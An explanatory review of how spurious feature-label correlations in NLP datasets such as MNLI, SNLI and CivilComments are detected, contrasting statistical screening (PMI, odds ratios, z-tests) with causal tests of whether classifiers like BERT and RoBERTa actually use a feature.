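# Choosing features for spurious-correlation debiasing by sufficiency screening or causal verification

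## Three questions to ask about a feature

Text classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and those examples often contain regularities that nobody intended. In MNLI, a dataset of English sentence pairs, pairs with "never" in the second sentence are labelled "contradiction" more often than other pairs are. A classifier trained on MNLI could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever "never" appears, which would raise its score on MNLI but make it fail on text where the association does not hold. Researchers call an association between a feature and a label a spurious correlation when it holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A feature is any property that an input can have or lack. Debiasing methods try to stop a classifier from relying on spuriously correlated features, and many of these methods need someone to name the features first.

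The association between a feature and a label is easy to count. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives training counts for a version of MNLI sorted by label and by the presence of a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Of the 14,671 pairs with such a word, 11,158 (76%) are contradictions, compared with 33% of all pairs. But these counts come from the data alone, so they cannot show that any model relies on these words. A model might label the same pairs correctly by working out what the sentences mean.

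Three questions need separate answers:

- Does the feature predict the label in the data?
- Does the trained model use the feature, so that its prediction changes when the feature does?
- Does the true label depend on the feature?

Counting how often a feature occurs with each label shows whether it predicts the label. Causal verification tests whether a model uses the feature by changing it, holding the rest of the input as fixed as possible, and checking whether the prediction changes. Whether the true label depends on the feature is a question about the task, which measurements on the model alone cannot answer. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a classifier that reads patient records from several hospitals. Each hospital has its own formatting habits and its own rate of the disease, so formatting predicts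 the diagnosis in the training records, but it has no bearing on whether the patient is ill. The test of whether the classifier relies on formatting is whether its prediction would change if the same patient's record came from another hospital.

### The task, the datasets and the models

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system labels the relation between a premise, such as "Met my first girlfriend that way", and a hypothesis, such as "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, as in this example, and "neutral" otherwise.

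The pair comes from MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. MNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect.

Writing hypotheses to order left patterns in their wording. The quickest way to write a false sentence is often to negate a true one, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that negation words were strong indicators of contradiction. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses labelled about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized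 Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that every hypothesis containing the phrase "nobody is" was labelled "contradiction" in the data he examined.

HANS is a test set for detecting a different shortcut, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made of the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) generated 30,000 pairs from templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", though the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The four models they trained on MNLI answered "entailment" for almost every pair. On the pairs where that was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

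CivilComments is a collection of online comments that raters marked as toxic or not. The version in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a suite of benchmarks that test models on unfamiliar data, also records whether a comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, including Muslim, Black and LGBTQ. A classifier might treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

These experiments repeatedly use two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both are first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and then on a labelled task. RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but is trained for longer and on more text in the first stage. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, which limits how far findings about them apply to current systems.

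Average accuracy hides shortcuts because the examples on which a shortcut fails are rare. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) therefore divided MNLI into six groups, by label and by whether a negation word is present, and reported worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. After standard training, which minimises average error on the training data with no debiasing, BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that the worst group for such models tends to be neutral pairs with a negation word.

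A model that treated "never" as a sign of contradiction would produce that pattern. So might a model that had seen too few neutral pairs with a negation word, which make up only 1,992 of the 206,175 training pairs. Sagawa and colleagues found that BERT had fitted at least 99.9% of the training pairs in every group, so its failures on the worst group appeared only on new pairs. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the feature chosen to define the groups. If that feature is the wrong one, worst-group accuracy can be high while the model fails on examples that nobody has grouped.

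### Where the answers come apart

The clearest side-by-side evidence comes from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), an automated pipeline for finding and testing features. A language model proposes candidate features, and statistical tests keep those associated with a label. A language model then writes counterfactual edits, which are small rewrites that remove a feature without changing the correct label, and the pipeline measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label changes. The table shows four of the results, with a judgement about the task itself in the last column. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

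| Feature | Model and data | Label it goes with | Change in that label's probability after removal | Does the true label depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | BERT, MNLI | Entailment (odds ratio 3.49) | −15.0 points | In part |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | RoBERTa, MNLI | Contradiction (odds ratio 5.39) | No detectable change (p = 0.91) | In part |
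| Sexual orientation terms | BERT, CivilComments | Toxic | −49.4 points | No |
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | BERT, CivilComments | Toxic | −66.8 points | Often |

Word overlap is predictive, and BERT uses it. Two different methods support this. HANS tests BERT on new sentences in which overlap is misleading, and the edits remove overlap from existing sentences.

The pattern in the second row is predictive, with a higher odds ratio than word overlap, but the test did not detect RoBERTa using it. BERT, trained on the same data, does use it, and its probability for "contradiction" falls by about 7 points when an edit removes the pattern. The association in the data is the same for both models, so it cannot by itself determine whether a model uses the feature. The RoBERTa result applies only to this pattern, since RoBERTa did respond when edits removed negation words from hypotheses more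 generally.

Ravuru and Srivastava give more prominence to another example, in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". Its odds ratio is 10.01, but the test did not show that either model uses it. This null result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test used only 27 pairs and, by their calculation, had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. By comparison, the RoBERTa result in the table comes from 78 pairs, and its effect is close to zero.

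How well a feature predicts the label depends on how the feature is defined. Screening for "negation", for example, can yield a strong or a moderate feature depending on which words are on the list. The introduction to *UNMASK* gives "never" an odds ratio of 2.86, but the paper's tables show that this figure is for a list of 21 negation words that includes "not" and "don't". The counts in *Mind the GAP* imply an odds ratio of about 7.4 for the shorter list of four words.

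The two CivilComments rows show that a causal test doesn't determine whether a model should use a feature. The test finds that the model uses both sexual orientation terms and insults. Mentioning gay people does not make a comment toxic, but calling someone an idiot often does, and a moderation system that ignored such words would be worse. Derogatory terms are therefore a legitimate feature, although the pipeline lists them as spurious. A model can still give a legitimate feature too much weight. The edits were supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, so a fall of 67 points suggests that BERT relies on the insult more than it should.

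Negation is a harder case, and the literature disagrees about it. Ravuru and Srivastava describe overlap and negation as logically independent of the relation between premise and hypothesis. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) take the opposite view in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They compare a director's name in a film review, which can be swapped without changing whether the review is favourable, with the word "not" in the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". With "not" blanked out, a human reader can no longer tell whether the hypothesis contradicts a premise about the differential adding up over time, so the word is necessary for the label, though it does not determine the label by itself.

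Joshi and colleagues have the stronger argument. A reader can infer little from negation without knowing the premise, which may be all that "independent" was meant to convey, but within a given pair negation often decides the answer. The association in MNLI therefore comes from both the meaning of negation and the crowd workers' habit of negating premises, and the counts don't separate the two. A good model should interpret "never" in light of the premise without relying on that habit. A debiasing method that taught it to ignore the word would do harm.

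### What debiasing does with the chosen feature

Most debiasing methods fall into four families. Rebalancing methods drop or reweight training examples so that the feature no longer predicts the label, or they train directly for accuracy on the worst group. Methods that train against a biased model fit a weak model to the suspect feature alone, then give less weight to the examples it already gets right. Erasure removes information about the feature from the model's internal representation. Augmentation adds training examples in which the feature appears with a different label. McCoy and colleagues did this by adding HANS-like pairs to the training set, which made the failures less severe.

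A few debiasing methods don't need a named feature. For example, Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. The other methods act on the feature they are given, whether or not the model used it and whether or not the label depends on it.

### The meanings of "sufficiency"

A common way to choose features is to look for those that seem enough on their own to bring about a label. "Sufficiency" refers to several measurements of this.

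The loosest question is whether the feature is associated with the label in the data. Contradictions make up 76% of the MNLI pairs with one of the four negation words, so such a word looks nearly sufficient for the label. A related measurement uses the model's predictions instead of the label. Ravuru and Srivastava take examples where the feature is present but the correct label isn't the one usually associated with it, such as entailment pairs that contain "never". They count how often the model predicts the associated label anyway, and compare that with the rate when the feature is absent. A higher rate when the feature is present suggests that the model relies on it but, as they point out, doesn't prove it, because something else about those examples may be responsible.

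Judea Pearl's probability of sufficiency for a feature and a label is the chance that adding the feature to an example that has neither would produce the label. Joshi and colleagues apply this to the true label and call a feature more spurious the further the probability falls below one. By that standard, negation words are far from sufficient for contradiction, despite their correlation with that label in MNLI, because inserting "not" into an arbitrary hypothesis will often yield a sentence that is true or merely possible. Pearl's probability of necessity is the chance that removing the feature would change the label. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) combines the two probabilities into a score for each unit in a classifier's last layer and uses the score to decide which units the classifier should rely on.

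Here, "sufficiency screening" means selecting a feature because the label, or the model's prediction of it, is observed more often when the feature is present. The term covers both observational measurements but not Pearl's, which requires knowing what would happen if the feature were added. Ronald Fisher's "sufficient statistic" is a different idea, a summary of a sample that keeps all the sample's information about an unknown quantity.

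## Theory of correlation and cause in labelled data

Sufficiency screening selects features by their association with a label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) make the strongest theoretical case for acting on association alone. They argue that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task. If so, every association between a word and a label is spurious, and a debiasing method can act on it without further testing.

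"Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it might follow a negation or be sarcastic. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which each feature, taken alone, leaves all labels equally likely. With two labels, this means p(y|x) = 0.5 for every feature x, where p(y|x) is the share of examples containing x that have label y. Only combinations of features then give information about the label.

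They also concede that relying on "amazing" helps if the goal is only to sort real film reviews accurately. Their standard is for datasets meant to teach or test an understanding of language, a narrower purpose than most classifiers serve.

### How biased collection creates an association

Gardner and colleagues then show how a dataset departs from this standard. Suppose someone collecting examples for a true competency problem dislikes one kind, such as an unfavourable review containing "amazing". The collector draws an example at random. If it has the feature x and the unwelcome label, the collector rejects it with probability r and draws again. Any example that is not rejected goes into the dataset.

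Let y be the welcome label and f the share of all examples that contain x. A draw has both x and y with probability f/2. With probability fr/2 it has x and the unwelcome label and the collector rejects it, in which case the process starts again. The chance of ending up with an example that has both x and y is therefore

p(x, y) = f/2 + (fr/2) × p(x, y), which gives p(x, y) = f/(2 − fr).

The same reasoning for examples with x and the unwelcome label gives f(1 − r)/(2 − fr). Adding the two gives p(x) = f(2 − r)/(2 − fr), and dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives

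p(y|x) = 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.2, the result is 1/1.8, or about 55.6%. Counts give the same answer. Of 1,000 draws that contain the word, 500 have each label. The collector rejects 100 of the 500 draws with the unwelcome label, so 500 of the remaining 900, or 55.6%, have the other label. Replacement draws pass through the same filter, so they arrive in the same proportion.

Collecting more data this way reduces the random error around 55.6% but doesn't move the figure towards 50%, because the size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. With 100 examples containing the word, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a bias of 5.6 points could easily pass for chance. With 10,000, the standard error is about half a point, and the bias is easy to distinguish from chance. (The paper's variance formula has one square too many, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Larger datasets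 therefore contain more detectable associations, and Gardner and colleagues base a statistical test on this.

Hiring more annotators helps only if their biases differ, and MNLI's crowd workers shared the habit of negating the premise.

Editing examples and relabelling them can remove a word's correlation with the label, but only if the edits change the label about half the time. Suppose a share p of the examples containing a word have the positive label, and edits leave the word in place but flip the label with probability s. The new share is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, which is 50% when s is one half, whatever p was. If every edit flips the label, 55.6% becomes 44.4%, so the bias reverses instead of disappearing. Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version, under independence assumptions they admit are unrealistic. Two existing sets of edits are consistent with this result. In a set of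 yes/no questions, edits flipped the label 43% of the time for the median word, and most word associations disappeared. Every edit flipped the label in a set of film reviews, and the associations stayed about as strong as before.

The derivation assumes that the unbiased share is 50%, so it can't show that unbiased language has this property. If the unbiased share is q, the same rejection process produces an observed share of q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − r)). An observed 55.6% could come from q = 0.5 and r = 0.2, or from q = 0.556 and a collector who rejects nothing (r = 0). The counts therefore can't confirm the argument's premise that every association is spurious.

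### Eisenstein's toy grammar

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a miniature language in which he could set both the associations and the causes. Every sentence is a restaurant review made up of a dish, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The label is the review's sentiment, which depends only on the verb and the adjective.

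The grammar first chooses a dish and a sentiment together, and a number α between −1 and 1 controls their correlation. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, these probabilities are 40% and 10%, so 80% of pizza reviews are positive, compared with 20% of sushi reviews. Yet changing the dish in a review never changes its label. For example, "the pizza was delicious" and "the sushi was delicious" are both positive. The association also depends on the town, since α would be negative in one that prefers sushi.

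Gardner and colleagues would also call "pizza" spurious, but the disagreement is about the rest of the sentence. A positive review has a plain verb and a favourable adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊; otherwise it has a negated verb and an unfavourable adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative review has a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective ("was disappointing") with probability β₋; otherwise it has a negated verb and a favourable adjective ("wasn't delicious").

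Suppose that both probabilities are 0.9, so people usually say what they mean without a negation. The adjective then predicts the label, because 90% of reviews with a favourable adjective are positive, but negation does not. "Delicious" predicts a positive review because of what it means and because negation is rare. Gardner and colleagues class such habits of usage as a form of bias, but Eisenstein reasonably objects that nothing here fits that description, since nobody has rejected any examples.

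At least one part of the sentence will predict the label unless α is 0 and both β₊ and β₋ are exactly one half. With those values, the four combinations of verb and adjective are equally common, and half the reviews with any given verb or adjective are positive. Even so, flipping the verb or the adjective alone always flips the label. A larger grammar would need more coincidences of this kind, so Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in real text will have some association with the label. A screen with enough data and a low threshold would flag almost all of them.

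### Is association necessary for a spurious correlation?

Eisenstein concludes that association is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, meaning one in which the label does not depend on the feature. For example, the word "delicious" predicts the label, but the correlation is not spurious because the label depends on the word.

In the balanced case, negation has no association with the label, but the label still depends on it. Negation is therefore not spurious, and the case is consistent with the claim that association is necessary for a feature to be spurious. The case does show that a lack of association alone does not make a feature safe to ignore.

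*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) provides a harder test. Its four-phrase training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still fit the set by memorising word pairs, but it will then misclassify "not very good", which contains "very good". Among the phrases with "good", "very" perfectly separates positive from negative, though deleting it would not change the sentiment of any phrase. "Very" is therefore part of a spurious pattern even though it is not associated with the label on its own.

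An association can also cancel out across a dataset. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes artificial data in which some irrelevant features have one association with the label in half the examples and the opposite association in the other half. Such a feature predicts the label within each half but not across the whole dataset.

Eisenstein's claim holds if "association" covers combinations of features and subsets of the data, but it fails for single features counted over a whole dataset, which is how screening usually works. The four examples below cover every combination of association and dependence.

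| Feature | Positive when present | Positive when absent | Does changing it change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pizza" (α = 0.6) | 80% | 20% | Never |
| Favourable adjective (β₊ = β₋ = 0.9) | 90% | 10% | Always |
| Negated verb (β₊ = β₋ = 0.5) | 50% | 50% | Always |
| "Very" in the four phrases | 50% | 50% | Never |

A screen for association would select "pizza" and the adjective but not the other two. Of the two it selects, only "pizza" is a sensible target for debiasing.

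Counting combinations as features solves the problem with "very", but a method that then removed every association it found would destroy the task. In the balanced grammar, the verb and adjective together determine the label. If "wasn't delicious" and every other pair were positive as often as negative, a model would have nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue more generally that balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, leaves no signal. They also doubt that balance is the right aim, because a model without default assumptions would do worse when a text gives little context. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader told only that someone received one can reasonably assume that the person is happy.

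### What counts cannot settle

Eisenstein knew the causes in the toy grammar because he had written them. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that someone with only inputs and labels can't, in general, recover the causes. Their example uses images of handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time.

Two different processes could have produced these figures:

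- The shape determines the label, apart from 25% random errors. The colour then copies the label, with 80% accuracy in half the data and 90% in the other half.
- The colour determines the label, apart from 15% random errors. The shape then copies the label, with 80% accuracy in half the data and 70% in the other half.

When the halves are pooled, both processes give the same frequency for every combination of shape, colour and label. For example, all three agree in 63.75% of cases. Colour is spurious under one process and shape under the other, so no analysis of the pooled data can show which feature to remove. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever a spurious feature is associated with the label, some other process would produce identical data with a different set of reliable features.

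They also trained models on both versions and tested them on images where the spurious feature usually pointed to the wrong label. A method designed to infer the division of the data scored 67% when shape was the reliable feature and 18% when colour was. Its built-in bias towards shape was correct only in the first case. A method given the half each image came from scored 66% and 85% in the same two cases.

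Knowing which source each example came from can therefore help distinguish reliable features from spurious ones, provided the spurious features behave differently across sources. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a simplified statistical model. Without such differences, even unlimited data may not identify the reliable features, and a few very different sources can help more than many similar ones. The paper also constructs cases in which the data do identify the reliable features but, under an assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can find them.

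How a non-causal association arose also matters. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two mechanisms, confounding and selection. In confounding, a hidden common cause affects both the feature and the label. For example, people who review books may write more cheerfully and give more "helpful" votes than people who review clothes, which would link cheerfulness to helpfulness. In selection, whether an example enters the dataset depends on both the feature and the label, as with the collector who rejects unfavourable reviews containing "amazing".

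Confounding and selection require different corrections. When the text determines the label and the association comes from confounding alone, the predictions of a model that ignores the feature should be statistically independent of that feature. When the association comes from selection alone and is otherwise non-causal, the predictions should be independent of the feature among examples with the same label. Veitch and colleagues warn that imposing the wrong condition may fail to remove the dependence or throw away useful information.

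Even a full causal account would leave a choice about what to remove. The brightness of the night and the range of the tides both depend on the phase of the moon, so each reliably predicts the other although neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use this example to show that a non-causal association can be stable and useful. They reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused harm. Eisenstein defends the causal definition on the grounds that non-causal associations are more likely to change between settings. That is a sound rule of thumb for the pizza and sushi example, but the moon example is an exception. He also holds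 that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

### Necessary and irrelevant features

Joshi and colleagues express such knowledge through Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the feature would change the label, calculated over examples that have both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, calculated over examples that have neither. To remove a word, they swap it for another that fits the sentence. They define both probabilities for a single context, with the rest of the text held fixed, and then average over contexts.

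They call a feature irrelevant if its probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both low, as with a director's name in a film review. They call a feature necessary if its probability of necessity is high but its probability of sufficiency is low, as with "not" in a natural language inference hypothesis.

An ideal model must use "not" because two inputs can differ in that word alone and have different labels. A model that ignored "not" would give both the same label and get at least one wrong. In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, "was delicious" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common, so a model with no information about whether the verb is negated can do no better than 50%. It can still label every review correctly if the only thing missing is the dish.

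To estimate the probability of necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in a random sample of 20 examples, then labelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is too small to rank negation above overlap, but both are clearly higher than punctuation.

These averages do not hold for every example. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis says she angrily remarked that something "will not work", the contradiction comes from "angrily", so removing "not" does not change the label. Conversely, a film's title is usually irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, but it matters when the reviewer puts another film "on a similar level as Titanic".

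A feature with a low probability of necessity may still be relevant, because it may be redundant. Wang and Jordan's *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, the source of Joshi and colleagues' framework, gives the example of a detector for "dog face and four legs". Removing a leg from the picture switches the detector off, but the picture still shows a dog. Similarly, a review that calls a film brilliant twice stays favourable if one "brilliant" is removed.

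*Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (2023) extends the distinction beyond text classification to questions about pictures. A person in the picture is irrelevant to "How many trees are in the picture?", while the opening words of a question can be necessary but not sufficient for answering it.

Both probabilities concern what would happen to individual examples, so frequencies alone do not determine them. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a formula that recovers the probability of necessity from frequencies under two assumptions:

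probability of necessity = (p(y|x) − p(y|not x)) / p(y|x).

The formula assumes that there is no confounding and that adding the feature never changes the label from y to something else. Eisenstein's grammar shows what happens when either assumption fails. For "pizza" and a positive label, the formula gives (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, but the true value is 0, because "pizza" and sentiment are confounded. For negation in the balanced grammar, it gives (0.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0, but the true value is 1. There is no confounding here, but adding a negation makes some reviews positive and others negative, and the two effects cancel.

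Because of this cancellation, even a randomised experiment could miss the effect of negation. If an experimenter negated the verb in a random half of the reviews, both halves would have the same share of positive labels. The effect appears only when the experimenter compares each review with its own edited version.

The probability of sufficiency behaves oddly in the balanced grammar. Negating the verb in any negative review with a plain verb makes the review positive, so negation has a probability of sufficiency of 1 for the positive label. By the same reasoning, it has a probability of sufficiency of 1 for the negative label. Joshi and colleagues measure spuriousness as one minus this probability, so by their definition negation isn't spurious here, even though negation alone doesn't help predict the label. Their description of negation as necessary but insufficient fits natural language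 inference better. A high probability of sufficiency means that adding the feature to an example without the label would produce the label, not that the feature is enough to predict it.

### From the label to the model

We can know how a feature relates to a label, and even know all the causes of the label, without knowing whether a trained model uses the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation by association alone, requiring only that the probability of a label given the feature differ from the label's overall probability. They add that a trained model may rely on only some of the features that meet this definition.

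Veitch and colleagues give the matching definition for models. A model is counterfactually invariant to a feature if its prediction stays the same whenever the feature changes and everything the feature does not affect is held fixed. Swapping "pizza" for "sushi" can therefore test both whether the true label changes and whether the prediction does, though Eisenstein's grammar covers only the true label.

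With α = 0.6, a model that uses only the dish would label 80% of the reviews correctly, and one that uses the verb and the adjective would label all of them correctly. Standard training might produce either model or something in between. Lin and colleagues used standard training on the digits whose labels depended on shape but were better predicted by colour. The resulting model followed colour, and its accuracy fell to 14.5% when colour became misleading. In the restaurant reviews, the genuine features are the better predictors, so the dish is less useful to a model, but only an experiment on the trained model can show whether it uses the dish.

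## Screening by statistics on data and predictions

The search for spurious correlations usually starts with the dataset, because counting requires no experiment or trained model. The simplest screens rank or test features by their association with the label. Others use patterns in a trained model's errors, which are more relevant to whether the model uses a feature but don't establish whether it does.

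### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues found the negation words in MNLI by ranking words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))] = log [p(label|word) / p(label)].

A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of zero. For the four negation words counted earlier, the share of contradictions is 76%, compared with 33% overall. The ratio is 2.3, so the PMI is about 0.83 in natural logarithms.

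The top words for contradiction in MNLI included "never" (in 5.0% of contradictions) and "no" (in 7.6%). None of the top words is very common, so crowd workers must have had many different habits. In SNLI, an older inference dataset whose premises are photo captions, the top words for entailment included "outdoors" and "animal". That habit may have come from the crowd workers' instructions, where the example had an entailed sentence about "animals outdoors".

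Pointwise mutual information (PMI) favours rare words. If three labels are equally common, a word that appears only once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible score. It would outrank "nobody", which appears in 2,381 SNLI training examples, 2,368 of them contradictions (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023, *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*). Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to each word's count for each label. The proportion of contradictions then falls from 100% to an almost neutral 34% (101 out of 301) for the rare word, but only from 99% to 92% for "nobody".

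Local mutual information instead weights the score by how often the word and the label occur together, which can push very common words to the top. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, only one of the top 15 word pairs for contradiction under this score was an explicit negation. Taking the logarithm of the frequency brought more explicit negations to the top. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much weight frequency gets, and none of these scores has a natural cut-off.

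### Odds ratios and Fisher's exact test

PMI also doesn't show whether an association could be due to chance. In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava combine the odds ratio with Fisher's exact test. The test uses the four counts of examples with or without the feature and with or without the label. It keeps the totals fixed and calculates how often shuffling the labels would produce an association at least as strong. The calculation is exact, so it works even when the counts are tiny.

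The odds ratio needs a significance test because it can be high for a pattern that occurs in only a few examples. Of the ten features that UNMASK selected for MNLI, the one with the highest odds ratio (10.01) is "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The reported percentages imply that this pattern occurs in only about six of the 1,500 validation pairs, five of which are contradictions. If labels were random, at least five of six pairs would be contradictions 1.8% of the time, which agrees with the reported p-value of 0.018.

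The association is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The odds ratio of 10 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 86, and it would drop to about 4 if one of the five contradictions had another label.

A feature can also have a large odds ratio even though the label is only modestly more frequent when the feature is present. The feature "premise and hypothesis share more than two words" has an odds ratio of 3.49 for entailment, but only 39% of the pairs with the feature are entailments, compared with 33% of the whole sample. The odds ratio is high because about three-quarters of pairs have the feature, and entailment is rare (about 16%) among the rest.

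Testing many features produces false positives. UNMASK tested 172 candidates against three labels, for 516 tests in total. If no feature were associated with any label, about 26 tests would still pass by chance at the usual 5% level. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/516, and accepts everything up to that point. The largest p-value to pass was about 0.004. A feature that is really associated with a label can still pass even if no model uses it.

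### Gardner and colleagues' z-statistic

Gardner and colleagues test each word against their premise that no single word should predict the label. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a given label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is one third. They tested 28,000 words at the 1% level with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests so that even one false positive is unlikely. This puts the threshold near z = 5.

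Suppose half the examples with a certain word are contradictions. The table shows how the statistics change when the word is ten times as common.

| | 100 occurrences | 1,000 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the label | 50% | 50% |
| PMI (without smoothing) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Odds ratio | About 2 | About 2 |
| z | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| Passes a threshold of 5? | No | Yes |

Only the z-statistic changes, because it measures the evidence for an association, not its strength. A word with a share of 50% passes at about 200 occurrences, while a word with 10,000 occurrences passes with a share of 36%.

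Gardner and colleagues wanted this sensitivity so that they could find common words with slight associations, which a PMI ranking misses, and they found a great many in SNLI. The words "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. A random 24% sample of SNLI had far fewer flagged words, because cutting a dataset to that size roughly halves every z.

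A high z also does not show that an association is spurious. Gardner and colleagues, who invented the test, applied it to the task of deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". The features were pairs of a verb and a preposition. One strongly associated pair was "have" with "of", which they say is not an artifact, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or unusual phrases.

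### Do the flagged words sway models?

Gardner and colleagues also provide the best evidence that words with a high z influence trained models. They took all words that appeared at least 20 times and assigned each to the label for which its z was highest. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model each word by itself, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability that the model assigned to the label.

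After training on SNLI, ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, assigned the associated label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

Each input contained a single word, so no accompanying word could have caused the difference, as one could in natural text. But single-word inputs look nothing like the training data, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence. The two sets of words also differ in meaning, so some of the gap may come from what the model learned in pretraining. And an average over 50 words doesn't show that any particular word has an effect.

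Comparisons on ordinary sentences suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got the label right. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the examples this classifier got right and 72.7% on the others.

Serrano and colleagues chose the 50 words with the highest z for each label, leaving out very common words such as "the". They then compared RoBERTa's accuracy on test examples that have the word's usual label with its accuracy on those that don't. For each comparison, they calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if the model's errors were scattered at random across the two sets. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ for SNLI and for a dataset of Quora questions that may or may not be duplicates. The evidence was mixed for QNLI, which pairs questions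 with sentences that may answer them, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.053 across three training runs.

Such gaps could have other causes. In SNLI, examples containing "favorite" usually have the neutral label, because a photo caption rarely reveals what anyone likes best. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the few with another label may be of lower quality. A model could do worse on those examples without relying on "favorite".

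### From 625 candidate patterns to ten

Lists of single words miss some regularities. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, and neutral hypotheses tend to be longer. Single words are also less informative in MNLI than in similar datasets. For the examples containing a given word, Serrano and colleagues measured how far each label's share was from an even split. The average gap was 2.2 points in MNLI, 5.7 in SNLI and 15.4 in the Quora data.

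UNMASK accepts any feature that a line of code can detect, including word combinations, sentence lengths and comparisons between the premise and the hypothesis. It starts from 5,000 MNLI pairs with equal numbers of each label. In the early stages, GPT-4o proposes features and Qwen3-32B checks them.

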